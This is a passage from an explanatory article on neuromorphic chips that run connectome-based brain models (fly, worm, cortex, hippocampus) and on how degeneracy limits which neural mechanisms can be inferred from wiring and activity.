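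A better solution was to let sending neurons share entries. Suppose 3,000 neurons connect to the same cell with a weight of 1. The effect on the cell is the same whichever of them fires, so the core can store a single entry, "add 1 to this cell", and all 3,000 neurons can send their messages to it. The number of entries a cell needs then depends on how many different weights its inputs have. Loihi 2 stored each weight in 9 bits, which allows at most 512 values, and no cell needed more than 165 entries. Sharing entries therefore cut the largest effective fan-in from 10,356 to 165 while all 10,356 connections still worked, and the connectome now fitted on 12 chips.

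Sharing entries increases traffic because a neuron has to send a separate message to each target. One neuron sends 9,783 messages per spike. Loihi 2 handles small messages efficiently, and in preliminary tests this version still ran faster than the 20-chip version.

The method also works only if the weights never change. If learning could change them, two inputs that both started with a weight of 1 would soon have different weights, depending on when each one fired, and each would need its own entry. A shared entry also doesn't record which neuron sent a message, and most learning rules require that information. Real flies learn to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock by changing their synapses, which this version of the chip can't do.

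### How close the chip came to the software

To check the chip, the Sandia team repeated an experiment from the original software model. They drove about 20 sugar-sensing neurons with random spikes, averaging 150 a second, and recorded the network for one second. Activity spread to a few hundred neurons, about 0.3% of the brain.

The input is random, so spike times differ from run to run even in the same software. The team therefore averaged each neuron's firing rate over ten trials on each system and plotted the chip's rates against the software's. If the two systems agreed perfectly, every point would lie on the diagonal.

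Most neurons fired at similar rates on the chip and in the software, but the fastest-firing ones fired less on the chip, and another set fired somewhat more. To find out why, the team added the chip's simplifications to the software one at a time.

The rates were low because of how the sugar neurons received their input. In the original model, each random input spike makes a sugar neuron fire. On the chip, each input spike only adds to the neuron's synaptic input, so the neuron responds later, and two input spikes close together can produce a single output spike.

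The high rates came from capping the connectome's weights, which run from −2,405 to 1,897, to fit the 9-bit range of −256 to 255. The cap changed only 1,091 connections, or 0.007% of the total, but it made a visible group of neurons fire too much, probably because it weakened some strong inhibitory connections.

With both changes in place, the software matched the chip, so the team had explained the errors as well as measured them. Few studies of this kind do both. However, the comparison covers only average firing rates in one experiment. The plot would look the same if two neurons each fired at the right rate but at the wrong times relative to each other.

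The table gives the time needed to simulate one second of activity. In the lower two rows, the team made every neuron fire at a set rate to see how traffic affects speed.

| Activity | Brian 2 (software) | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment | 4,419 ms | 53.8 ms | 12.4 ms |
| All neurons at 5 spikes a second | 10,660 ms | 948 ms | 757 ms |
| All neurons at 40 spikes a second | 13,990 ms | 5,793 ms | 4,800 ms |

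In the sugar experiment, the chips were 82 times as fast as Brian 2 with the finer time steps and 356 times as fast with the coarser ones, which required rounding the 1.8-millisecond delay between neurons to 2. At 40 spikes a second, the chips were less than three times as fast as Brian 2 and ran slower than real time. The chips' work grows with the number of spikes, whereas Brian 2 takes nearly as long for a quiet network as for a busy one. The sugar experiment therefore strongly favors the chips, because 99.7% of the neurons stay silent. The team didn't compare the chips with a graphics processor (GPU), which can also run such simulations quickly.

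### How close the software came to the fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the original model and tested it on living flies. They took connection strengths from the connectome and used each neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits other cells. Nearly everything else came from earlier recordings and models. They had one free parameter, the 0.275 millivolts that each synapse contributes, and set it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding organ, so the team could check many predictions by watching whether a fly extended its proboscis.

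For the largest test, the researchers bred flies in which light activates one chosen type of neuron. They did this for 106 types and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but most types have no effect, so always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 92 of them (87%). The model's positive predictions are more impressive, since 10 of the 11 were correct. It found 10 of the 14 types that trigger extension. Of all 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were correct. Excluding this screen, 84% were correct.

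Some other predictions would have been hard to get right by luck. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons instead suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar, which bitter-sensing neurons can do. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model also did well on a separate circuit that makes flies groom their antennae. Two groups of movement-sensing neurons in the antenna connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, though one might expect both to do so from the synapse counts alone. Imaging of the cell's activity matched the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

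Shiu and colleagues also switched neurons off. The model was right about five of the six neuron types it predicted a fly needs to respond to water, and about four of the five it predicted were unnecessary. It therefore passes the intervention test for many changes to single cell types in these circuits. This success depends on the actual wiring. When the team shuffled the connection weights at random, the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas they did so in every simulation with the correct weights.

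The model's failures seem to come from biology it leaves out. Activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, perhaps because Phantom quiets another inhibitory neuron that normally restrains the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to quiet. Another cell type, Usnea, is important for feeding in flies but not in the model, which has no neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules). When the team disrupted a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been switched off.

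The results also depend on the model's assumption that glutamate, which can excite or inhibit cells in flies, is inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false positive rate in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%. Changing the strength of every synapse by 30% mattered much less, lowering overall accuracy from 91% to between 85% and 88%.

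Shiu and colleagues don't expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. They tested which neurons respond and what the fly does, while the Sandia team compared firing rates. The chip's small errors in rate may therefore be harmless if the same neurons still activate MN9. The Sandia team could check this by repeating the 106 activations on the chip. At 54 milliseconds per simulated second, 30 trials of each would take about three minutes to run. Until someone does this, the evidence that the chip can predict the effects of interventions in a fly is indirect, because it depends on the chip's resemblance to the software in the sugar experiment.

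### A worm with two spiking neurons

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* describes a model of all 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, with 3,119 connections, on a single chip. The team stimulated two touch-sensing neurons near the tail, PLML and PLMR, for 300 milliseconds. They compared the chip only with a software model, not with a worm. The software model came from OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the worm, and ran on a standard simulator called NEURON.

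On both systems, only the two touch neurons spiked. The team also ran a network of just these two cells, with no connection between them, and the spike comparison gave exactly the same result. The agreement in spiking therefore does not measure how well the chip reproduced the other 300 neurons or the wiring.

The evidence that the chip preserved spike timing is also weaker than it first appears. The team measured the difference between two spike trains as the smallest total edit that turns one into the other. Adding or deleting a spike counts as 1, and moving a spike counts as 1 for every 20 milliseconds. The chip's spike trains were 5.6 away from the reference and 12.2 away from random trains with the same average rate. The team concluded that the chip reproduced spike timing faithfully.

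But a neuron that fires at regular intervals will resemble another regular neuron more than a random one, even if their timing is unrelated. Each neuron's spike count differed by one between the two systems, which accounts for 1 of the 5.6. The other 4.6 corresponds to shifting spikes by a total of about 91 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds for each of roughly 18 spikes. The touch neurons fired about every 16 milliseconds, so two regular trains with unrelated timing would be about 4 milliseconds apart on average. The chip matched the firing rate well, but there is little sign that it matched the timing of individual spikes.

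Agreement in voltage was worse. In the full network, the correlation between the chip's voltages and the reference was 0.43, where 1 means they rise and fall together and 0 means no relation. For the two touch neurons alone it was −0.14, because their voltages followed similar patterns but out of step. The voltage changed in 18 neurons on the chip but only 13 in the reference, so the signal reached more cells than it should have. The average voltage error in the full network was only 0.2 millivolts, mostly because nearly all the neurons stayed at rest. The team got these results after searching for the settings that gave the best match.

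A spiking model is a poor fit for *C. elegans*, which lacks the genes for the sodium channels that produce ordinary spikes. A few of its neurons fire slower, calcium-based spikes, but most signal with graded voltage changes, as the retina's light receptors do, and integrate-and-fire cells can't transmit these. On the chip, only the touch neurons reached the firing threshold, so the other 16 active cells must all have been their direct targets, and the signal went no further. In a living worm, the signal from a touch on the tail passes through intermediate neurons to motor neurons, and the worm moves forward.

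The chip model also treats gap junctions as connections that carry spikes. Real gap junctions are direct electrical contacts between cells, and they let even small voltage changes through. Loihi 2 can attach a number to a spike message, so the same hardware may be able to run a model with graded signals, but this one uses standard all-or-nothing neurons.

The full simulation took 26 milliseconds on the chip and 31 seconds on a small, low-power Nvidia computer, a 1,200-fold difference. The chip drew about half as much power, so it saved energy almost entirely by finishing sooner. As with the fly, almost all of the network's neurons were silent, which favours the chip.

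### A square millimetre of cortex

Researchers have checked another model on more machines than they have any of these. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann designed it to represent the sensory cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, using 77,169 integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each of its four layers has an excitatory and an inhibitory population. Anatomical and physiological data determine the probability of connections between populations, but the program draws the individual synapses at random. Unlike the neurons in the fly model, its neurons don't correspond to particular cells in an animal.

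van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, ran this model on SpiNNaker, the predecessor of SpiNNaker 2, and on a conventional computer cluster. SpiNNaker's designers had planned for about 1,000 inputs per neuron and time steps of 1 millisecond. The cortical model has closer to 10,000 inputs per neuron, counting those from outside the patch. It also needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds because its synaptic currents fade within about half a millisecond. The team had to run it at a twentieth of real time. At first the machine lost spikes, because too many cores sent their messages at the start of each step. The team solved this by making each core wait for a random time before sending.

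Two runs of this network with different random numbers soon have completely different spike times, so the team compared statistics. For each of the eight populations, they measured the spread of firing rates, how irregular the intervals between spikes were, and how strongly pairs of neurons tended to fire together. They also ran the reference software three times with different random numbers to see how much these statistics vary by chance. SpiNNaker differed from the reference about as much as those runs differed from each other, so any error from the chip's less precise arithmetic was too small to distinguish from chance variation.

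This baseline shows how close two correct simulations should be, which makes it much better than the random spike trains in the worm study, which show only how far apart two unrelated ones are.

The hardware has since become much faster. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, ran the model in real time on SpiNNaker, with some cores updating neurons while others processed incoming spikes or generated the random input from outside the patch. According to Plesser, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Building on models*, this reduced the energy for each spike delivered to a synapse to 0.6 microjoules. In 2018, SpiNNaker had used 5.9 microjoules, almost the same as the cluster's 5.8. neuroAIx, a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips, has run the model 20 times faster than real time. Conventional processors and GPUs have also run it faster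 than real time, so running the model at the brain's speed no longer requires neuromorphic hardware.

None of this makes the model more like cortex. Plesser and colleagues report that it has much less low-frequency activity than recordings from real brains show, and that it may react less to a single extra spike. It also combines several types of inhibitory cell into one, although some functions of cortex seem to depend on how those types interact. It performs no particular task because Potjans and Diesmann wanted a general model of the tissue.

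Some of these faults come from modelling a small patch of cortex on its own. When researchers linked similar patches into a model of all the vision-related areas on one side of a macaque's cortex, some of the missing slow activity appeared. Any machine that runs the small model correctly will also lack this activity, so it could match the software in every comparison and still differ from a brain in a way an electrode would easily detect.

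### Shrinking a hippocampus to fit the hardware

The fly, worm and cortex models all ran on digital machines. Memristor hardware holds far smaller networks, so a team has to shrink its network to fit. *Scaled Hippocampus-inspired Neural Networks on Neuromorphic Memristive Hardware* (Kilgore, Kopsick and colleagues, 2026) began with a software model of CA3, a part of the rodent hippocampus involved in memory. The model has 89,226 neurons of eight types and about 250 million synapses, but the hardware had 20,000 memristors.

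The reduced model had 179 neurons of three types and 17,996 synapses. A program tried thousands of settings and scored the resulting networks. Continuous, rhythmic activity counted for 80% of the score, realistic firing rates for 10%, and closeness to the expected connectivity for 10%.

The small networks kept the rhythm, which the program had mostly selected for, but lost other features of the full model. Firing rates rose well above realistic levels, though adding more inhibitory cells brought them down somewhat. Basket cells, a type of inhibitory neuron, fired far more in unison, and their synchrony score rose from 0.04 to 1.03. A minority of the excitatory pyramidal cells produced most of the spikes in the full model, while in the smallest version they all contributed almost equally.

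The memristors were imperfect, but their random variation helped keep the rhythm going, and the physical hardware did better than a simulation of it.

Kilgore and colleagues also found that the software reference changed between simulator versions. They had taken their target firing rates from the full-size model in an older version of its simulator. In the newer version, the same model fired at such different rates that it scored almost nothing when compared with its earlier results. Teams that validate a chip against one piece of software should probably check first that the software gives consistent results across versions.

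### Comparing hardware directly with living cells

Vallejo-Mancero and colleagues recorded the spontaneous activity of cultures of about 400 neurons and compared it with simulations and with a digital neuromorphic design called HEENS, in which many small processors carry out the same instruction at once. *Real-time execution of SNN models with synaptic plasticity for handwritten digit recognition* estimates that a chip of one square centimetre could hold 2,560 of these processors. Vallejo-Mancero and colleagues report that HEENS reproduced the collective activity of both the cultures and the simulations with several network layouts.

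This is more direct evidence than a comparison with software alone, but it only addresses the activity test. Cultured neurons often alternate between quiet periods and bursts that spread through the whole network, and many different networks can produce that pattern. An intervention would be a stricter test and fairly easy to arrange. Researchers could block the inhibitory synapses in the dish with a drug, delete the inhibitory connections on the chip, and check whether the bursts change in the same way.

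### Newer chips and control of a body

One recent chip reproduces the brain's shape but not the firing of its neurons. People's Daily Online (July 2026), in *世界初のニューロダイナミクスチップが誕生*, reported the "world's first neurodynamics chip", from Peking University and the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology. It stores numbers in phase-change memory, a material whose conductance drifts predictably over time, and uses the drift to do part of the calculation. In its main demonstration, the chip reconstructed the folded surface of the cortex as a three-dimensional mesh, taking 2.12 milliseconds per step and running up to 478 times as fast as a GPU. That could help surgeons find their way during an operation.

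None of the fly, worm or cortex systems controls a body. The worm model leaves out the muscles, and the fly model stops at the motor neurons. Other teams have used chips to control movement, but with small circuits built for the task. Examples include worm-inspired steering on the first Loihi and insect-inspired navigation on BrainScaleS-2.

Connecting a full connectome to a simulated or robotic body would be a harder test than the sugar experiment, where the input stays the same whatever the network does. A real fly that extends its proboscis a moment too late may miss the food, and then its sugar neurons stop firing. With a body attached, a small timing error would change the network's next input, so errors that hardly affect a one-second average could build up.

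## Does knowing how neurons fire reveal the mechanism that makes them fire?

A recording of a neuron's voltage is rarely enough to identify the mechanism that produced it. When Wang's team fitted equations to the output of the NeuroDyn chip, the fitted model matched the voltage closely, but its sodium conductance was about half the chip's actual setting. Different mechanisms can produce the same activity, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. A chip tuned only to match recorded firing may therefore have the wrong mechanism, and the error will go unnoticed until the chip is used under conditions it wasn't tuned for.

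Whether activity counts as "the same" depends on the measure. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) calls a model neuron degenerate if very different parameter values give equivalent behaviour, which could mean the same frequency, the same firing pattern or the same share of time spent bursting. A stricter measure leaves fewer matching sets of parameter values, but often still more than one.

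### One resting voltage, two explanations

Suppose a membrane has only sodium and potassium channels, all of them permanently open. With the reversal potentials given earlier, +45 and −90 millivolts, its voltage settles where the two currents cancel:

V = (45 gNa − 90 gK) / (gNa + gK)

Cell A has a sodium conductance of 1 nanosiemens and a potassium conductance of 5.75 nanosiemens. Cell B has three times as much of each. Both rest at −70 millivolts, so you can't tell them apart by recording their voltage at rest.

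A drug that blocks half the potassium channels doesn't distinguish the two cells either. The ratio of the two conductances is still the same in both cells, so both rise to about −55 millivolts. But a steady current shifts each cell's voltage by the current divided by the cell's total conductance, so an input of 67.5 picoamperes raises cell A by 10 millivolts and cell B by only 3.3.

A chip built like cell A to imitate cell B would match the recording and pass the drug test, but it would respond to synaptic input three times as strongly as cell B. An intervention can reveal a wrong mechanism only if the intervention's effect depends on the part that is wrong.

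### Twenty million versions of one rhythm

Real circuits have far more parameters. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) searched for all the ways a model could produce the pyloric rhythm, the lobster stomach rhythm that the electronic neuron restored.

In this rhythm, three groups of cells burst in a fixed order. The pacemaker cells fire first and inhibit the other two groups. When the inhibition ends, the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron rebounds and fires, and the pyloric (PY) neurons follow more slowly. Then the pacemaker cells burst again. The model has one cell for each group, eight ion currents per cell, and seven inhibitory synapses.

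The team took five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real cells in isolation. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, the highest being enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost constant. Then they simulated every combination.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
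| The three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 measures of the rhythm fall within the range of 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 measures are within 10% of one chosen medium-speed circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells could produce a rhythm within the lobsters' range. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, including zero, so some of these circuits had different wiring diagrams. Only the synapse from LP to PY was constrained, and it was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in just 0.1% of the successful circuits. Biologists had already found that this synapse is weak in the animal.

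Most synapses varied over the whole range even among the 633 nearly identical rhythms in the last row of the table. So the similarity between the circuits wasn't just the result of a loose standard, even though the lobsters' cycles vary fairly widely, from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds.

A later paper, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, found a similar result with simpler model neurons. Its circuits had to have very similar timing, yet 7 of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

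Animals vary too, though less than the models. In a keynote abstract in *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (CNS\*2018)* (2018), Eve Marder says that many of the parameters that matter to the circuit differ two- to sixfold between individual crustaceans.

Degeneracy has limits, since 97.8% of the combinations failed the lobster standard. Some of those that passed would probably fail in a living animal. Prinz and colleagues tested each circuit under a single set of conditions, and they point out that requiring it to work under several neuromodulators could rule out more combinations.

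### Circuits that come apart when heated

Crabs live through large temperature swings, which change the speed and conductance of every ion channel, some more than others. Heating a circuit is therefore a convenient way to look for hidden differences. In *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013) used a drug to isolate the pacemaker cells of 14 crabs and warmed the cells from 11 to 31 °C.

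Up to 19 °C, the pacemakers sped up together, and the spread between animals did not grow significantly. Above 19 °C, three kept speeding up until 31 °C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. In those that stopped, some oscillations shrank gradually until they disappeared, while others switched off abruptly from full size.

A simple model of the pacemaker suggests why. When every process in the model sped up by the same factor, the rhythm got faster and never failed. When the potassium channels' gates sped up more than the conductances grew, as measurements suggest they do, the rhythm stopped above a critical temperature. Models with very similar rhythms at 11 °C could behave very differently when hot. A digital chip that imitated warming just by running faster would speed up every process equally, so its rhythm would never fail.

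Drugs give equally varied results. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 versions of the three-cell circuit that all kept the rhythm between 10 and 25 °C, then deleted one current at a time to mimic a perfectly selective drug. In one version, deleting a fast potassium current severely disrupted the rhythm at 10 °C but left it almost normal at 25 °C. In another, deleting a calcium-dependent potassium current only slowed the rhythm at 10 °C but silenced the circuit at 25 °C. For most currents, about half of the 36 versions reacted differently at the two temperatures.

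Several currents produce the rhythm together, and their relative contributions can change with temperature. In one model pacemaker, the fast potassium current did much to end each burst in the cold, and the calcium-dependent one gradually took over as the cell warmed, while the rhythm kept its shape. So a chip could match the cell's response to a drug at one temperature but not at another. These results come from models, but *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* found similar variety in two species of living crab, whose rhythms failed at different temperatures and in different ways from one animal to the next.

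### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Nobody knows the full mechanism that makes a crab's neurons fire, so it is hard to tell whether an analysis has found it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by analysing a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's "behaviours" and each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

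"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred mattered for only one or two games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed does a small general job, such as part of an addition, that the game happened to use while starting up. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that it was a Donkey Kong transistor.

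Correlations were misleading in other ways too. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting it. Patterns across 64 transistors showed that they don't work independently, even though pairs of them were almost uncorrelated. Activity averaged over small areas had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation.

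Another method, Granger causality, infers that one region influences another if the first region's past helps predict the second's future. It correctly detected that the chip's registers (small stores for numbers) affect its accumulator, which holds results. During the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, which certainly exists.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are noisier and far more parallel than microprocessors, and that a typical neuron has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that most of the differences make their microprocessor easier to study than a brain, because it is small, has one type of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time. If a method fails on the chip, we need some other reason to trust it on a brain.

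The experiments were also crude. The simulated chip only started the games, which nobody played, and each game used many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from the lesions if the chip had repeated one operation, such as an addition. Good experimenters try to isolate functions this way, though it is much harder with an animal.

Better data would solve only part of the problem. *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research* (2018), which Kording co-wrote, argues that recording every unit would reveal common causes that otherwise stay hidden, but that working out causes in a large system would still be extremely hard. Lesions in living tissue have a further drawback because the remaining tissue usually compensates for the damage.

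Lesioning one part at a time can also miss parts that back each other up. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a method for finding which neurons a connectome model needs, has a separate category for neurons that the model can lose one at a time but not together. Testing every pair of parts would be laborious even in the 6502, which has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors.

*Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) uses the study as a model for tinnitus research, and *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) draws on it to recommend testing methods on fully known systems, even trivial ones. Wang's team could tell that their sodium estimate was wrong only because they had set the true value themselves. Neuromorphic chips would suit this kind of testing well.

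The study is less discouraging for copying a brain than for understanding one. The simulated 6502 runs its games correctly because the simulation's makers had the complete wiring diagram and knew how a transistor responds to its inputs, so they didn't need to analyse the chip's activity. Copying a brain the same way would require an equally good description of every type of neuron and synapse, which a connectome doesn't supply.

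A model can also be built from recorded activity without a wiring diagram. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes an artificial neural network trained on 900 minutes of recordings from 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex. The network predicted how the neurons would respond to new images, and its units shared the neurons' preferences for orientation and position. It reproduced activity well, but its core has no counterparts for individual cortical synapses, so nobody can use it to predict what cutting one would do.

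### A worm's signals don't follow its wiring

The nematode *C. elegans* is the natural choice for testing how much a wiring diagram alone can explain, because biologists have mapped its connections more thoroughly than any other animal's. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time. They recorded the other neurons' responses using a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises, as it does in active cells. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

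In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron clearly responded to the first. The true number is higher, because the team counted only responses that were reliable across trials. Directly wired pairs were more likely to respond than pairs with several steps between them, so the wiring matters. But many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response.

A signal can also take indirect routes, so the team compared its measurements with a simulation that followed every path in the connectome. The simulation took the strength of each connection from anatomy and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene activity. Neuron pairs with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But across all the measured pairs, the agreement score was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response every time.

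To test whether the connections were right and only their strengths were wrong, the team let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fit the measurements, without adding connections. Agreement improved but was still poor. Part of the gap comes from chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

The measured map also better predicted which neurons are active together without stimulation. This is a useful check because those recordings came from different worms that lacked the light-sensitive protein.

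The low score should be interpreted cautiously. The simulation's assumptions about timing may be wrong, which would lower the agreement even if the connectome were a good guide. The genetically altered worms were also sluggish, crawling freely at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. But the directly wired pairs that didn't respond are a problem for the wiring diagram even if the simulation is wrong.

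The atlas is a much better test of a worm on a chip than the earlier comparison with software, which used one stimulus to two touch neurons. Researchers could stimulate each neuron on the chip in turn and compare the responses with the worm's. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* already does this in software for a core group of neurons that control movement.

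### Predicting a fly's vision from its wiring and a task

Researchers who know what a circuit is for can use that knowledge to infer some of the details that its wiring doesn't show. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects movement (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024).

Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all taken from the connectome. The connectome doesn't give the neurons' time constants or resting potentials, or the strength of a single synapse. The team assumed that all neurons of a type have the same time constant and resting potential, and that synapses have the same strength in all connections between the same two types. This left only 734 unknown numbers, which a computer adjusted until the network could estimate motion in short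 video clips. The team used no recordings of neural activity to build the model.

They trained 50 such models from different starting points and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Biologists know whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light, and the median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the two families of cells that first respond to the direction of movement.

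The models needed both the right wiring and training. With the right wiring but random values for the 734 unknowns, they still predicted most light and dark preferences but predicted direction preferences poorly. Trained models also did poorly when they included only which cell types connect, not which individual cells do.

Even so, wiring and task together didn't determine the mechanism. One type of cell, T4c, responds to upward movement in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups. T4c preferred upward movement in the first group (average task error 5.297), preferred downward movement in the second (5.316) and had no preference in the third (5.357). A model could therefore have T4c cells that prefer the opposite direction, with an error only 0.4% higher. Designers who tested a chip only on the task would have little reason to notice the difference.

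Sparse wiring probably helped. The team built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each network's activity from its wiring and task. When each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, the recovered activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the original. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38 because there were many more unknown connection strengths to fit. Adding even rough estimates of those strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

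The fly results look much more encouraging than the worm results, but the two projects tested different things. Lappalainen and colleagues predicted the preferences of cell types in a regular, well-studied circuit whose function they knew. Randi and colleagues compared response sizes in about two-thirds of the pairs of neurons in the worm's head, where no single task can supply the missing values. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) adds that values fitted for one task may not carry over to another, and proposes inferring the missing values from measurements of the molecules at each synapse.

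How exact a model's wiring has to be also depends on the question it is meant to answer. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models the fly larva's brain and reports that the number and strength of each neuron's connections control the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring controls where each input goes.

### How many neurons need recording

Combining the wiring with a few recordings may work better than using either alone. Suppose neuron A drives B and B drives C. If B multiplies its input by 2 and C multiplies its input by 3, C's output is 6 times A's. The result is the same if B multiplies by 3 and C by 2. Recording only A and C can't distinguish the two cases, however long the recording, but recording B as well can.

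Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar analysed this problem for large networks in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises their theory as saying that one wiring diagram is often compatible with many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to identify the right pattern.

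In the fly models, for example, whenever T4c preferred upward movement, two of the cell types that feed into it, Mi4 and Mi9, also had the correct preferences for light and dark. In the models where T4c preferred downward movement, those preferences were reversed. An experimenter could therefore reject the wrong models and infer the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 by recording only T4c.

No fixed number of recorded neurons is enough for every network. A neuron that doesn't influence any recorded cell, directly or indirectly, leaves no trace in the data. Researchers also need to know how the neurons connect. If they fit a network to a small sample of cells without that information, it can match every recorded cell and still have the wrong mechanism.

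### Telling harmless differences from damaging ones

Degeneracy is also the best reason for optimism about neuromorphic hardware. If lobsters can produce the same rhythm with very different synapses, a chip doesn't have to copy any particular lobster's synapses to produce it. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* similarly argues that one fitted number in a model can represent the combined effect of many details, and that the proper way to test it is to check whether the model's predictions come true.

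Some parameters still need more care than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 versions of the pyloric circuit and found that the rhythm survives changes to synapses better than changes to the cells' own ion channels. The fly brain on Loihi 2 instead puts the detail in the synapses, with carefully weighted connections between neurons that all have the same properties. That may suit a circuit that mainly passes signals along. In the software version of the fly model, changing every synapse by 30% did little harm. But the design would probably be wrong for a circuit that generates a rhythm by itself.

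Designers also can't choose each value separately, because the values have to fit together. In the chain of three neurons, suppose one animal multiplies by 1 and then 6, and another by 6 and then 1. Both multiply by 6 overall, but a chip built from the averages, 3.5 and 3.5, would multiply by 12.25. Neuroscientists routinely average measurements across animals, so a designer using their data could realistically build a circuit that doesn't work like any of the animals measured.

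The table lists tests that could reveal whether a difference matters.

| Change in the animal | Equivalent on the chip | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inject a brief current into one cell | Inject a scaled current into its counterpart | Wrong total conductance or connection strength |
| Block one ion current in steps | Reduce the same current in the same steps | The wrong current doing the work |
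| Warm or cool the tissue | Change each modelled process by its own temperature factor | Processes that balance only at one temperature |
| Silence cells alone and in pairs | Delete their counterparts | Missing or extra backups |
| Stimulate each neuron in turn | Do the same | Missing connections or wrong signs |

Combining two of these tests is stricter than running each separately, as the drug tests at 10 and 25 °C showed. In a rhythmic circuit, the timing of an injected current also matters. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a pulse can shift a cell's place in the cycle, and the shift reveals how strongly the neurons are connected.

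Nobody can run every combination, so it makes sense to start with those for which the surviving candidates predict different results. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a way to estimate all the sets of values for 31 conductances that could have produced a crab's recorded rhythm. Researchers could simulate an experiment on a sample of these sets before running it. If every candidate predicts the same result, researchers can't use the experiment to tell them apart.

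Researchers might be able to study a whole brain in manageable pieces. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using stimulation experiments to turn the fly's wiring diagram into a map of causal effects. It predicts that much of the brain's activity comes from small, nearly independent groups of neurons. If so, researchers could test one group at a time, but the prediction is based on the connectome and still needs experiments to confirm it.

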